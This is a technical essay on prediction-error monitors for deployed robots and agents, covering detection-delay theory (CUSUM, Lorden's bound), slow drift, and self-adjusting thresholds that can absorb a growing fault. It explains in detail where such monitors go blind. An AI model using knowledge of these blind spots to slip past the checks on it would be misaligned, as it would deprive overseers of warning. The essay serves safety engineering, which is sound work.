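# Failures that precede any detectable signal: the limits of prediction-error monitoring for deployed agents

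## How prediction-error monitors work and how a failure can come first

Prediction-error monitoring supervises a deployed robot or software agent when nobody is checking each of its actions. A learned model predicts the agent's next sensor readings, and the monitor compares the prediction with the actual readings. A growing mismatch sets off an alarm, which can trigger an emergency stop or call in a human operator. The method needs no list of possible faults. A slippery floor, a damaged motor and a shifted camera can all make the readings differ from the model's predictions, so in principle a single error measure can detect all of them.

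An alarm helps only if it comes while the agent can still recover. Sometimes the agent fails first. For example, a walking robot may already have fallen by the time the prediction error reaches the alarm threshold.

### A monitor made from a trained agent's own world model

Domberg and Schildbach (2025) built a simple monitor of this kind in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. They trained their agent with DreamerV3, an algorithm introduced by Hafner and colleagues in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). DreamerV3 trains a policy and a world model together. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), algorithms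 of the Dreamer family train the policy largely on sequences generated by the world model, so the agent needs much less practice in the real environment. These sequences usually have no further use after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept generating them.

At every step an encoder compresses the sensor readings into a compact internal state. The policy picks an action for that state, the world model predicts the state that should follow, the policy picks an action for the predicted state, and the loop runs on for 16 steps. A decoder turns each imagined state back into sensor readings and into a predicted reward, the score that the agent learned to maximise. Sixteen real steps later the monitor has the true readings and can compute the prediction error for step t:

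e(t) = (1/16) × Σ |predicted reading(t+i) − observed reading(t+i)|, summed over i = 1 to 16.

A second formula of the same form gives the error in the reward. Because each score averages sixteen terms, a new fault at first affects only one term of the newest available score, and it takes another 15 steps to affect all sixteen. Domberg and Schildbach also smoothed their plotted error curves, which spreads out a sudden jump further.

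An agent's predictions contain some error even when nothing is wrong. The noise floor is the range and shape of these normal errors, and the detector is the rule for deciding when an error is too large to be one of them. The simplest detector is a fixed threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which scores a short window of recent observations and actions and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

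A detector's false-alarm rate is how often it fires when nothing is wrong. Lowering the threshold makes the detector fire sooner but also causes more false alarms, so its speed means little without its false-alarm rate. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measured both for monitors of simulated robots and games. Their own test took 17.6 steps on average to fire when a low level of noise was added to a simulated walker, while an older method, which compares observations with the forecasts of several models at once, took 2.7. But the older method's false-alarm rate averaged 27.5 per cent across the robot-control tasks, against at most 1 per cent for the new test, and Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that the older method may be faster partly because it fires so easily.

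### What the error did when something changed

Domberg and Schildbach first let a simulated two-legged figure walk normally for 500 steps, during which the smoothed prediction error stayed at or below 2. They then raised gravity by 50 per cent. The figure soon dropped to its knees, and for the rest of the run it repeatedly struggled up and fell again. The error rose at each fall. The torso's height visibly departed from its prediction, while the forward position of the right foot showed no notable change. Domberg and Schildbach describe the rises in error as coinciding with the falls and report no threshold, detection delay or false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether an alarm would have come before the first fall.

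In another simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ball and hold it at a target. At step 480, the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint so that the same command turned the elbow further, as a sudden actuator defect might. The ball began to bounce in the gripper, and the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But the error had already peaked at around 1.5 during the first 100 steps, while the arm was working normally and fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the broken elbow would therefore have fired on the healthy arm too. Normal error varies with what the agent is doing, so a detector that ignores the current activity needs a threshold above the highest normal peak to avoid false alarms.

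The real-world test used a 600-gram quadcopter flying around the corners of a square. When someone hit it with a broomstick, the prediction error showed a clear peak, then returned to its earlier level once the drone had steadied itself. The peak therefore marked a disturbance rather than a failure. The error during normal flight fluctuated more than in the matching simulation, partly because the real drone climbed more slowly.

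Domberg and Schildbach found that the average error could not separate some changes from noise, although individual readings had often shifted noticeably. They argue that a defective joint concentrates its effect in a few readings, so averaging over all the readings can hide it, whereas a change such as stronger gravity tends to spread small errors over many. For such cases, they suggest watching single readings or small groups of them.

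These changes were all abrupt. Gravity changed from one step to the next, and the broomstick struck in an instant. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, objects that real sensors usually degrade gradually, as when a camera fogs over or a laser scanner's calibration slips by small amounts. A sudden change affects the prediction error in full at once, while slow drift starts within the noise floor. Detecting a broomstick strike is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will detect slow drift.

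### Do the model and the policy fail in the same places?

The monitor checks the world model's predictions, but the policy chooses the actions that can make the agent drop a ball or fall over. A network that learns to compress and rebuild its training data rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests that the agent is in a situation unlike its training data. Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is also unreliable on observations that produce a noticeable prediction error, since it learned from the same data at the same time. A safety monitor needs the converse to hold as well, that the policy does not become unreliable while the predictions remain good.

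Robots often succeed in unfamiliar circumstances, so the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts a failure only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. It still predicted 91 per cent of failures. Training a monitor on the same data as the agent can also mislead it. In a small grid world, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always crossed from left to right and so had almost never seen the back of a door. When they placed the agent on the other side, their monitor flagged the back of the door as a novelty, although the door had not changed. Training from both sides of the map raised the monitor's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

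Failures that don't raise prediction error are more serious, because the monitor gives no warning. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) tracked Dreamer-type world models through training, with a planner using each model to choose actions. In 10 of 12 runs, the error in predicted total reward kept falling while control collapsed. These results compare successive stages of training, not faults in a deployed machine, so they don't show how often this happens in deployment, but they do show that good prediction doesn't guarantee good control. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that applies directly to deployment. If an actuator weakens, each command produces a smaller movement and the scene changes less, so the world model has less change to predict and its error can fall even though the machine is faulty.

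*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested language-model agents that had to track a changing situation over many steps. In most of the runs that broke down, the agent's picture of the situation went wrong before its actions did, by a median of two steps. However, that measurement compared the agent's picture with the true state, which a monitor in the field can't access. On the whole, the assumption seems to describe a tendency that needs checking for each agent. Domberg and Schildbach themselves caution against reading prediction error as a direct measure of safety.

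### The order of events

Suppose a walking robot develops a fault in a knee motor at step 100. Up to step 118, it could still avoid falling by crouching. It falls at step 130, and the alarm sounds at step 142.

The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm, here 42 steps. The time to collapse is the time from the start of the fault to the failure of the policy, here 30 steps. Hong subtracts one from the other to obtain the survival gap:

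survival gap = time to collapse − detection delay = 30 − 42 = −12 steps.

A negative gap means that the failure came first. Hong uses the term "collapse before awareness" for episodes in which the policy collapses before any tested detector fires. The term comes from a simulation in which robots fell over while their sensor readings drifted.

If a faster detector fires at step 124, the survival gap becomes 30 − 24 = +6 steps, so the alarm comes before the fall. The robot still falls, because its last chance to crouch was at step 118. That step is the recoverability horizon, the last point in an episode at which a stated intervention still succeeds with a stated probability. The horizon depends on the intervention as well as the fault. Catching the robot with a safety cable might work until step 128, in which case the alarm at step 124 would be early enough. *RESCUE* (2026), which estimates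 the horizon by testing interventions on failed robot runs, found that alarms often came after it. A useful alarm must precede the horizon by at least the time the intervention takes to begin, and a positive survival gap does not guarantee this.

The measured delay also depends on when counting starts. Zollicoffer and colleagues count from the first step at which a change is observable, which can be later than the step at which it occurs. If the knee motor loses only its top strength, a robot on level ground may walk for a long while before any reading shows the loss. The detector may look prompt by their measure, but this report counts from the fault, so the delay includes the time before the loss was observable.

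### Three situations behind "no detectable signal"

When a robot falls without its monitor raising an alarm, "no detectable signal" can describe three different situations, which call for different remedies.

A failure may also come first because the detector was slower than it needed to be, when a better rule applied to the same readings would have fired in time. Li and colleagues studied faults that rotate, stretch or shrink a robot's commanded movements. Such a fault can push the world model's error in only four or six directions, depending on the robot, but the error has many more dimensions. The usual monitor adds up the error over all of them, so the model's ordinary mistakes obscure the fault's effect. Li and colleagues instead used a directed score, which keeps only the part of the error that this kind of fault could produce. They compared the two scores by the probability that a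 faulty stretch of data ranks above a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 254 simulated faults, the directed score did better by as much as 0.38. However, the designer has to know in advance what form the fault will take, which gives up some of the generality that made prediction error attractive.

The available readings may also have contained too little evidence for any detector to catch the fault in time. Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, in *Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear Dynamic Descriptor Models*, quantify this evidence for linear systems with random noise of a known size. They compare the distributions of readings with and without a fault using the Kullback-Leibler information, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. In their example, an electric motor is sampled every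 0.4 seconds, and a constant disturbance of the input voltage gives a value of 0.037 over two samples and 0.593 over five, about sixteen times as much. The measure also sets an upper limit on how much the fault can stand out from the noise in any error signal computed from those readings. If such a motor ruined its load within two samples, a better calculation could not make up for the three missing samples. Detecting the fault in time would require another sensor or a load that survives longer. The limit is always relative to a false-alarm rate, because a detector that raised an alarm constantly would catch every fault immediately.

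Finally, the fault may leave no evidence at all. Eriksson and colleagues call a fault detectable only if it can produce observations that a fault-free system could not. Suppose a robot's only position sensor has read ten centimetres too far to the left since the robot was switched on. On open, level ground, its readings are exactly those of a healthy robot standing ten centimetres further left. The world model predicts them well, so the error stays in the noise floor, and the robot walks off the edge of the platform. Neither waiting longer nor using a more sensitive threshold helps. Atarmla (2026) proves in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that a monitor required to tolerate a class of harmless drift also cannot reliably detect faults that resemble that drift, whatever its decision rule and however long it runs.

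A negative survival gap can occur in all three situations, and several detectors can fail to fire in any of them. If another detector fires in time on the same recording, at the same false-alarm rate, the original one was too slow. Showing that the evidence was too thin or absent requires an argument that covers every possible detector, including untried ones.

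## Why every detector needs time: the theory of detection delay

A mathematical argument that covers every possible detector can show that a failure came too quickly for any of them to catch from the same readings. Such arguments come from a branch of statistics called quickest change detection. In its standard problem, a detector receives prediction errors one at a time. The errors are independent of one another, and they follow one probability distribution, f0, until an unknown moment and another, f1, from then on. The detector has to raise an alarm soon after the change, using only the errors received so far.

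Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the subject to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. The central problem is still the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms.

### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

The best-known detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. For each new error X(n), it computes a log-likelihood ratio:

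Z(n) = ln [ f1(X(n)) / f0(X(n)) ].

Z is positive when the error is more typical of the fault than of normal running, and negative when it is less typical. CUSUM adds Z to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + Z(n)), starting from W(0) = 0.

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold.

Suppose that normal errors follow a Gaussian distribution, that X is the error measured in standard deviations from its normal mean, and that the fault raises the mean of X by δ. The formula then simplifies to Z = δ(X − δ/2). With δ = 1, the errors 0.3, 1.4, −0.2, 2.1 and 1.2 contribute −0.2, 0.9, −0.7, 1.6 and 0.7, and W moves through 0, 0.9, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.5. None of these errors is remarkable alone, since even in normal operation about one error in 56 is larger than 2.1. W rises because several moderately high errors occur close together.

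Z averages −δ²/2 in normal running, so without the reset to zero, a long period without faults would push the total far below zero. A later fault would then have to cancel that deficit before it could raise an alarm.

Page's rule requires a guess at the faulty distribution. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for trained agents, uses a version with no explicit guess. It subtracts the normal mean and a fixed slack k from each error and adds up the results. In the Gaussian case, this is the same detector with k = δ/2, where δ is the fault size, so choosing k implicitly chooses δ.

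### The lower bound on delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, put the theory on its modern footing. He measured false alarms by γ, the mean number of steps before a false alarm in normal running. He measured delay by its average in the least favourable case, over every possible fault time and every possible run of earlier errors. For large γ, no detector can do better than

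worst-case delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler information for a single error. It equals the average of Z once the fault is present, so it measures how much evidence each step supplies. The numerator, ln γ, is the amount of evidence the detector must collect.

The logarithm comes from an argument that Bartroff and Tartakovsky set out. In it, a separate test starts at every step, adds up Z from that point, and fires when its sum reaches ln γ. In normal running, each test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever firing. Lorden proved that the first alarm from any of them then comes, on average, no sooner than step γ. CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ is exactly this collection of tests. After a fault, the test that started at its onset gains KL per step on average, so it reaches ln γ after about ln(γ)/KL steps. A harder proof shows that no other rule improves on this delay when γ is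 large. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS* (Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues, 2017) reports that Moustakides later proved that CUSUM also has the smallest possible worst-case delay at every finite γ.

For a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations, the KL divergence is δ²/2. With γ = 10,000 steps, ln γ is 9.21 and the formula gives a delay of about 18.4/δ² steps.

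| Shift in the mean error (standard deviations) | Evidence per step (KL) | Delay from ln(γ)/KL (steps) | Delay from a finer approximation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |

The formula is a large-γ approximation, so at γ = 10,000 the delay can fall below it, as the last column shows. A threshold of ln γ guarantees at least γ steps between false alarms, but for a shift of 0.5 it yields more than 80,000, so the designer can lower the threshold and detect the fault sooner. The finer figures come from treating W as a continuous random walk. The threshold x solves e^x − x − 1 = γ × KL, and the delay is (x − 1 + e^(−x))/KL.

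If a policy collapses 25 steps after a fault, the best detector will therefore fire in time, on average, only if the fault shifts the errors by at least about 0.86 standard deviations according to the simple formula, or about 0.75 according to the finer one. If the shift is only 0.5, even the best detector with this false-alarm rate will on average fire too late.

Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes that past data leave CUSUM's total at zero just as the fault begins. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, instead averaged the delay over runs with no false alarm before the fault. The choice makes little difference to the conclusion, because Lai showed that a generalised CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under both criteria, as *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) recounts.

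The delay depends far more on the size of the shift than on the false-alarm rate. For a controller that takes 50 steps a second, γ = 10,000 means a false alarm every 200 seconds, which few operators would accept. One false alarm a day corresponds to γ of about 4.3 million. Under the simple formula, this raises the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 18 steps to 31, while doubling the shift cuts the delay to a quarter. A more accurate world model shrinks the normal errors, so the same fault produces a larger shift when measured in standard deviations.

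Delays can be very short when evidence is plentiful. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. Each token, roughly a word or part of a word, supplies 3.5 units of evidence, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens.

These figures assume a detector tuned to the true fault. By the finer approximation, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 with γ = 10,000 takes about 520 steps to detect a shift of 0.25, while one tuned to 0.25 takes about 150. Real prediction errors are also rarely Gaussian, and experimenters disagree about how well CUSUM performs on the errors of learned world models.

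### Slow drift

Drift supplies almost no evidence at first. Suppose the mean error grows by c standard deviations per step. After t steps the mean has moved by ct, so that step supplies (ct)²/2 units of evidence. Over n steps the total comes to about c²n³/6. Setting this equal to ln γ gives a rough delay:

n ≈ (6 ln γ / c²)^(1/3).

With γ = 10,000, the delay is about 82 steps at c = 0.01 and 28 steps at c = 0.05. The accumulated evidence grows with the cube of time, so only an eighth of the evidence needed for detection has arrived by the halfway point. At c = 0.01, a monitor still looks almost normal at step 41, halfway to detection. A drift ten times slower takes about 4.6 times as long to detect, and by then the mean error has moved less than half as far.

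Li and colleagues use the same accounting for faults that distort a robot's commanded movements, taking the expected delay to be the time until the accumulated information reaches a threshold. However, the cube-root formula is only a heuristic. Lorden's bound and Lai's extension of it assume that evidence eventually arrives at a steady rate, but under drift it arrives faster and faster. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* points out that Lai's version also requires the distribution after the change not to depend on when the change began. Drift does not meet this requirement either, because its size at any given time depends on when it began.

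The formula also assumes that the designer knows c. An ordinary CUSUM tuned to a sudden shift of 1 has a slack of 0.5. With c = 0.01, its total does not tend to rise for the first 50 steps and, ignoring random fluctuations, reaches ln γ after about 93. Tuning it to a shift of 2 increases this to about 130 steps. If the drift stops before the mean error exceeds the slack, the total never tends to rise, and any alarm is largely due to chance. A threshold that adjusts itself to recent errors may adjust to the drift as well, so that no alarm is raised.

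Some faults grow for a while and then settle at a fixed level. *Sequentially detecting transitory changes* derives the exact optimal rule for detecting these faults under Lorden's criterion. The rule resembles CUSUM, but how it updates its total depends on the permitted false-alarm rate as well as on the distributions.

### A race between evidence and instability

Whether these delays matter depends on how quickly the machine fails. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers.

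A robot begins to tip over. Its deviation from upright grows by a constant proportion each step, as small deviations do in many unstable systems, so after t steps it is the initial deviation times e^(λt). The robot falls when the deviation reaches a failure size, which gives

time to collapse = (1/λ) ln(failure size / initial size).

The time to collapse is 39 steps if λ is 0.1 per step, the initial deviation is 1 centimetre, and the robot cannot recover from a deviation of more than 50 centimetres.

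Suppose the fault shifts the prediction errors by a constant amount. By the simple formula with γ = 10,000, a shift of 1 triggers an alarm after 18 steps, which is 21 steps before the robot falls (a survival gap of +21). A shift of 0.5 triggers one after 74 steps, which is 35 steps after the fall. The alarm and the fall coincide at a shift of about 0.69. If the errors drift instead, the alarm and the fall coincide when the drift c is about 0.03. A drift of 0.05 triggers an alarm 11 steps before the fall, and a drift of 0.01 triggers one 43 steps after it.

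The error can stay constant while the robot leans further and further because the world model predicts each observation from the latest one. Once the robot is leaning, the prediction starts from a leaning robot, and a model that has learned how the body tips will predict the next part of the fall correctly. The error then contains only the continuing effect of the fault.

If the model has not learned how the body tips, the error may grow in proportion to the lean. Evidence then also accumulates exponentially, and the total reaches ln γ roughly when the current shift in the error reaches 2√(λ ln γ), here 1.9 standard deviations. The alarm comes first if the lean produces a larger shift than this before the robot falls. If the shift were 10 standard deviations at the point of failure, the alarm would precede the fall by about 16 steps, but if it were only 1, the robot would fall first. Doubling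 the rate of instability, λ, raises the required shift to 2.7 and cuts the 16-step lead to less than 7.

The example also shows why shrinking the initial disturbance is a weak remedy. Halving it delays the failure by only (ln 2)/λ, or 7 steps. If the same change also halves the constant shift in the errors, the detection delay quadruples.

### How feedback control hides a fault

A feedback controller measures the difference between where a limb should be and where it is, and adjusts its command to close the gap. This keeps a machine working despite small faults, but it also removes the most obvious sign of them.

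In another invented example, a leg motor normally uses half its maximum command to hold a robot up. The motor loses 1 per cent of its original strength per step. The controller compensates by raising the command, which reaches two-thirds of the maximum after 25 steps and the full maximum after 50. Until then the leg stays almost exactly where it should be. After step 50 the controller cannot raise the command any further, so the leg sags and the robot begins to fall. A monitor that compares only intended and actual positions has no clear evidence of the fault until step 50, when the safety margin is already gone.

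A world model that takes the command as an input can predict that a stronger command should move the leg, so the leg's failure to move produces an error. But the error grows gradually, as in the slow-drift problem, and the monitor has to accumulate enough evidence before the controller reaches its limit.

Li and colleagues studied a related problem on a real robot arm. They introduced an offset at the base joint that the joint encoders, which measure joint angles, could not register. The joints appeared to be at the correct angles, but the arm missed its target by about 36 millimetres. Their image-based world model revealed the offset, and correcting for it reduced the error to between 3 and 5 millimetres.

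### Delays that engineers add

The bound assumes a detector that uses each error immediately and weights it optimally. Practical monitors usually wait longer, often for sensible reasons.

Averaging is the most common cause of detection delay. In a moving average over 20 errors, a sudden shift takes 20 steps to have its full effect. A shift just large enough to cross the threshold therefore triggers the alarm after 20 steps, and one twice that size triggers it after about 10. Exponential smoothing, which mixes each new error with the previous average, also lags. When the new error has a weight of 0.1, the average takes 7 steps to cover half of a sudden shift and 22 to cover nine-tenths. Detectors that compute statistics over a rolling window, such as the slope or range of recent readings, also mix healthy and faulty data until faulty data fill the window. Mittag and colleagues include a detector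 of this kind in their benchmark and note that its performance depends on the window length.

Many monitors require several exceedances in a row before they raise an alarm. If each error after a fault has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, a single exceedance takes 2 steps on average, three in a row take 14, and five take 62. However, the stricter rules also cause fewer false alarms, so they can use a lower threshold. With independent Gaussian errors and γ fixed at 10,000, a single-exceedance rule takes about 300 steps to detect a shift of 1, a three-in-a-row rule about 84, and CUSUM about 15. For a shift of 5, the single-exceedance rule usually fires on the first step, whereas the three-in-a-row rule cannot fire before the third. Requiring repeats therefore speeds up detection of faint faults but delays detection of severe ones, which often leave the least time to respond.

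A monitor that predicts many steps ahead can't check its predictions until those steps have happened. If a policy collapses 25 steps after a sudden fault, most of those steps would pass before the fault affected every term of Domberg and Schildbach's 16-step score.

A cautious threshold adds delay less visibly. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the highest score on a held-out set of normal data as its threshold, and Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune this rule for speed. If the set contains n independent scores, the next normal score has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. The size of the set, rather than a deliberate choice, therefore determines the false-alarm rate and with it the delay.

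Measurements may also reach the monitor late or not at all. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) proves that a bound of Lorden's form still holds when the measurements travel over an unreliable connection.

### Detection with a deadline

Average delay is a poor target when an alarm after the fall is worthless. A detector that usually fires within 5 steps but occasionally takes 200 may have the same average as one that always takes 20. Transient change detection replaces the average with a deadline of m steps. *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (2012) counts an alarm after the deadline as a miss. *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile* (Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2017) minimises the worst-case probability of a miss while capping the probability of a false alarm during a stated period.

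Egea-Roca and colleagues apply this approach to satellite navigation, where safety standards specify how quickly a receiver must warn its user of an unreliable position. Multiplying that time by the sampling rate gives m. They also prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed interval, because a long mean time between false alarms does not guarantee a low probability of one during a particular landing, for example.

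The best rule depends on the deadline. For a deadline of m = 1, Moustakides proved that the optimal rule fires when the latest log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. With no deadline, CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's criterion. For deadlines in between, Egea-Roca and colleagues knew of no optimal rule in 2017. They proposed the finite moving average, which adds the last m log-likelihood ratios and compares the sum with a threshold. Guépié and colleagues arrived at the same type of test by optimising a family of CUSUM-like rules, and their analysis covers faults whose size changes over time. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that the finite moving average matches an optimised sliding-window CUSUM as the permitted false-alarm probability approaches zero.

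Egea-Roca and colleagues prove simple guarantees for the finite moving average. Let S be the sum over m steps and h the threshold:

probability of a false alarm within M steps ≤ 1 − [P(S < h when nothing is wrong)]^M

probability of a miss ≤ P(S < h when the fault fills the window).

Suppose the deadline is 25 steps and the designer allows a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in any 1,000 steps, which is about as strict as γ = 10,000. With Gaussian errors, the threshold is then 3.7 standard deviations of the sum. The test's probability of detecting a shift in time is at least 11 per cent for a shift of 0.5, 52 per cent for 0.75, 90 per cent for 1 and 99 per cent for 1.2. CUSUM's average delay is 25 steps for a shift of 0.75, so a designer who matches the average delay to the time to collapse gets little better than an even chance of a timely alarm. A 99 per cent chance requires a shift 1.6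 times as large.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on the deadline that any detector can meet with a stated probability. For a shift of 1, a 90 per cent detection probability and the same false-alarm limit, the bound's leading terms come to about 9 steps, compared with 25 for the finite moving average. The bound holds only for long monitoring periods, and the best achievable deadline may lie anywhere between the two figures. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) points out a practical weakness of the moving average, which seems to be sensitive to a mismatch between its window length and the duration of the change.

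### Correlated errors

All the calculations so far assume independent errors. In practice, a world model's errors tend to come in runs, because a model that predicts badly on a patch of gravel will keep doing so until the robot has crossed it. Overlapping predictions add to the effect. Consecutive scores in Domberg and Schildbach's monitor share 15 of their 16 observed readings.

Lorden's bound still holds in a modified form. Lai replaced KL divergence with the long-run average evidence per step, computed from the probability of each error given the errors before it. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) proves similar bounds for the higher moments of the delay as well as its average.

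Correlation between errors can make detection much slower. Suppose the correlation is ρ for errors one step apart, ρ² for errors two steps apart, and so on. For a lasting shift in the mean, the evidence per step then falls by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 at ρ = 0.5 and 9 at ρ = 0.8. The simple formula's 18-step delay for a shift of 1 becomes 55 and 166 steps respectively. In the 25-step deadline example, ρ = 0.5 lowers the chance of catching a shift of 1 from 90 per cent to roughly 23 per cent.

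A detector that ignores the correlation between errors appears faster, but it counts one stretch of bad predictions as many separate pieces of evidence and so raises more false alarms. Restoring the intended false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which lengthens the delay again. Li and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much more their detector's score varies in normal running than it would with independent errors, then multiplying the information needed for an alarm by that factor.

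Li and colleagues also identify a form of correlation that waiting cannot overcome. Part of a world model's error may stay constant throughout a recording session, for instance because of how someone set up the equipment that day, and the detector cannot distinguish this constant error from a small fault. They prove that a fault smaller than the usual variation between sessions is undetectable within one session, however many episodes the monitor combines. Recording some fault-free data in the same session removes this limit, provided somebody knows the machine was healthy at the time.

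## Faults that a monitor cannot see at all: the theory of undetectable drift

A machine's normal prediction errors change as it ages. Joints loosen and lenses collect dust, so a threshold chosen at installation may eventually produce constant false alarms. Engineers can avoid this by letting the monitor adjust the threshold as it runs. The adjustment keeps the false-alarm rate on target, but it can also raise the threshold in step with a slowly growing fault.

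### A threshold that adjusts itself

Atarmla analyses one of the simplest monitors of this kind. At each step t, the monitor compares a score, such as the prediction error, with a threshold q(t), and raises an alarm if the score is higher. It then updates the threshold:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α).

Here e(t) is 1 if there was an alarm at step t and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and the gain η sets how fast the threshold moves. The examples below use α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, with scores measured in standard deviations of the normal noise. An alarm then raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.0005, so one alarm balances 19 quiet steps.

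With these settings the monitor fires on one normal step in 20. Nobody could stop a robot that often, so a single alarm means little, and a supervisor has to watch the alarm rate instead. Its long-run value follows from adding up the update over T steps and rearranging:

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × (number of alarms − αT)

number of alarms / T = α + [q(T+1) − q(1)] / (ηT).

As long as the threshold stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. For example, if the threshold has moved by 2 after 100,000 steps, the alarm rate over that period is 5.2 per cent. The derivation does not depend on where the scores come from, so a fault of any limited size leaves the long-run alarm rate at 5 per cent.

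Gibbs and Candès proved a guarantee of this kind in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), for a method that adjusts a confidence level rather than the threshold itself. Atarmla's results apply approximately to that method when η is small. The guarantee holds however the data behave, which makes it attractive for machines whose surroundings change unpredictably. But Atarmla points out that, for the same reason, an on-target alarm rate is evidence only that the update rule is working, not that the machine is healthy.

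### How many alarms a fault can produce

Suppose a fault suddenly and permanently raises every score by 1. If the scores are Gaussian, the alarm rate jumps from 5 to 26 per cent, and the frequent alarms push the threshold up. Once the threshold has also risen by 1, it is as far above the scores as it was before the fault, so the alarm rate returns to 5 per cent even though the fault is still present. By the first equation above, this rise takes 1/0.01 = 100 more alarms than normal. Half of these extra alarms come in roughly the first 400 steps and nine-tenths within about 1,700.

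Atarmla proves that a lasting step of height δ yields δ/η extra alarms, to within one alarm, however long the fault lasts. The proof runs two copies of the monitor on the same random noise, one with the fault and one without. Whenever only the faulty copy fires, its threshold rises by η relative to the other's. The two thresholds start equal and end up δ apart, so the faulty copy must fire about δ/η more times than the healthy one, or about 100 more times when δ = 1 and η = 0.01.

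If a fault grows by c per step, the threshold has to rise by c per step on average to keep pace. It rises by η × (alarm rate − α) per step on average, so the alarm rate settles at α + c/η.

| Growth of the fault per step | Size of the fault after 10,000 steps | Long-run alarm rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.0095 | 95 | 100 |

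The alarm rate depends on how fast the fault grows, not on its size. A fault that grows by 0.0001 per step has shifted the scores by 10 standard deviations after 100,000 steps, yet the alarm rate is still 6 per cent. The alarm sounds at every step only when the fault grows by η(1−α) = 0.0095 per step, because the threshold must then rise at every step to keep up. A fault that stops growing at size B produces about B/η extra alarms, regardless of how long it took to develop.

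The step and ramp results assume independent noise, but the long-run guarantee does not. Atarmla checked them in simulations with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05. Steps of 0.5 to 3 produced 10 to 60 extra alarms, matching the prediction exactly in each of 50 runs. In another run, a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 26 per cent, while a gradual fault that reached 8 standard deviations never raised it above 14 per cent. These simulations confirm the algebra on artificial noise but did not involve a real machine.

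The adjustment matters little when a sudden fault brings a robot down within a few dozen time steps. In the 25 time steps after a jump of height 1, the threshold rises by only about 0.05, and the monitor fires six or seven times instead of once. The adjustment is dangerous when a fault develops over thousands of time steps.

### Watching the alarm rate

A rise in the alarm rate from 5 to 6 per cent is small but detectable. A second detector can count alarms over a long window and fire when the count is unusually high. The window length needed depends on how much the alarm rate normally fluctuates.

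Treating alarms as independent overstates this fluctuation. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm slightly less likely, which spaces the alarms more evenly. Atarmla derives the size of this effect. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, a detector that accounts for the effect needs a window of about 2,000 steps to recognise the 6 per cent rate once that rate has settled, while one that treats alarms as independent needs about 4,300. If the fault grows ten times more slowly, the detectors need about 20,000 and 430,000 steps respectively.

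Atarmla compared the two calibrations on identical simulated data. When drift raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points, the correctly calibrated detector caught it in all 40 runs, and the other detector caught it in none. Neither fired in the fault-free runs, although 40 runs are too few to show that their false-alarm rates were equal.

Better counting therefore reveals part of what the adjustment hides. But harmless wear that changes the scores at the same speed also produces a 6 per cent alarm rate, so the count cannot distinguish it from a fault.

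### Rolling baselines

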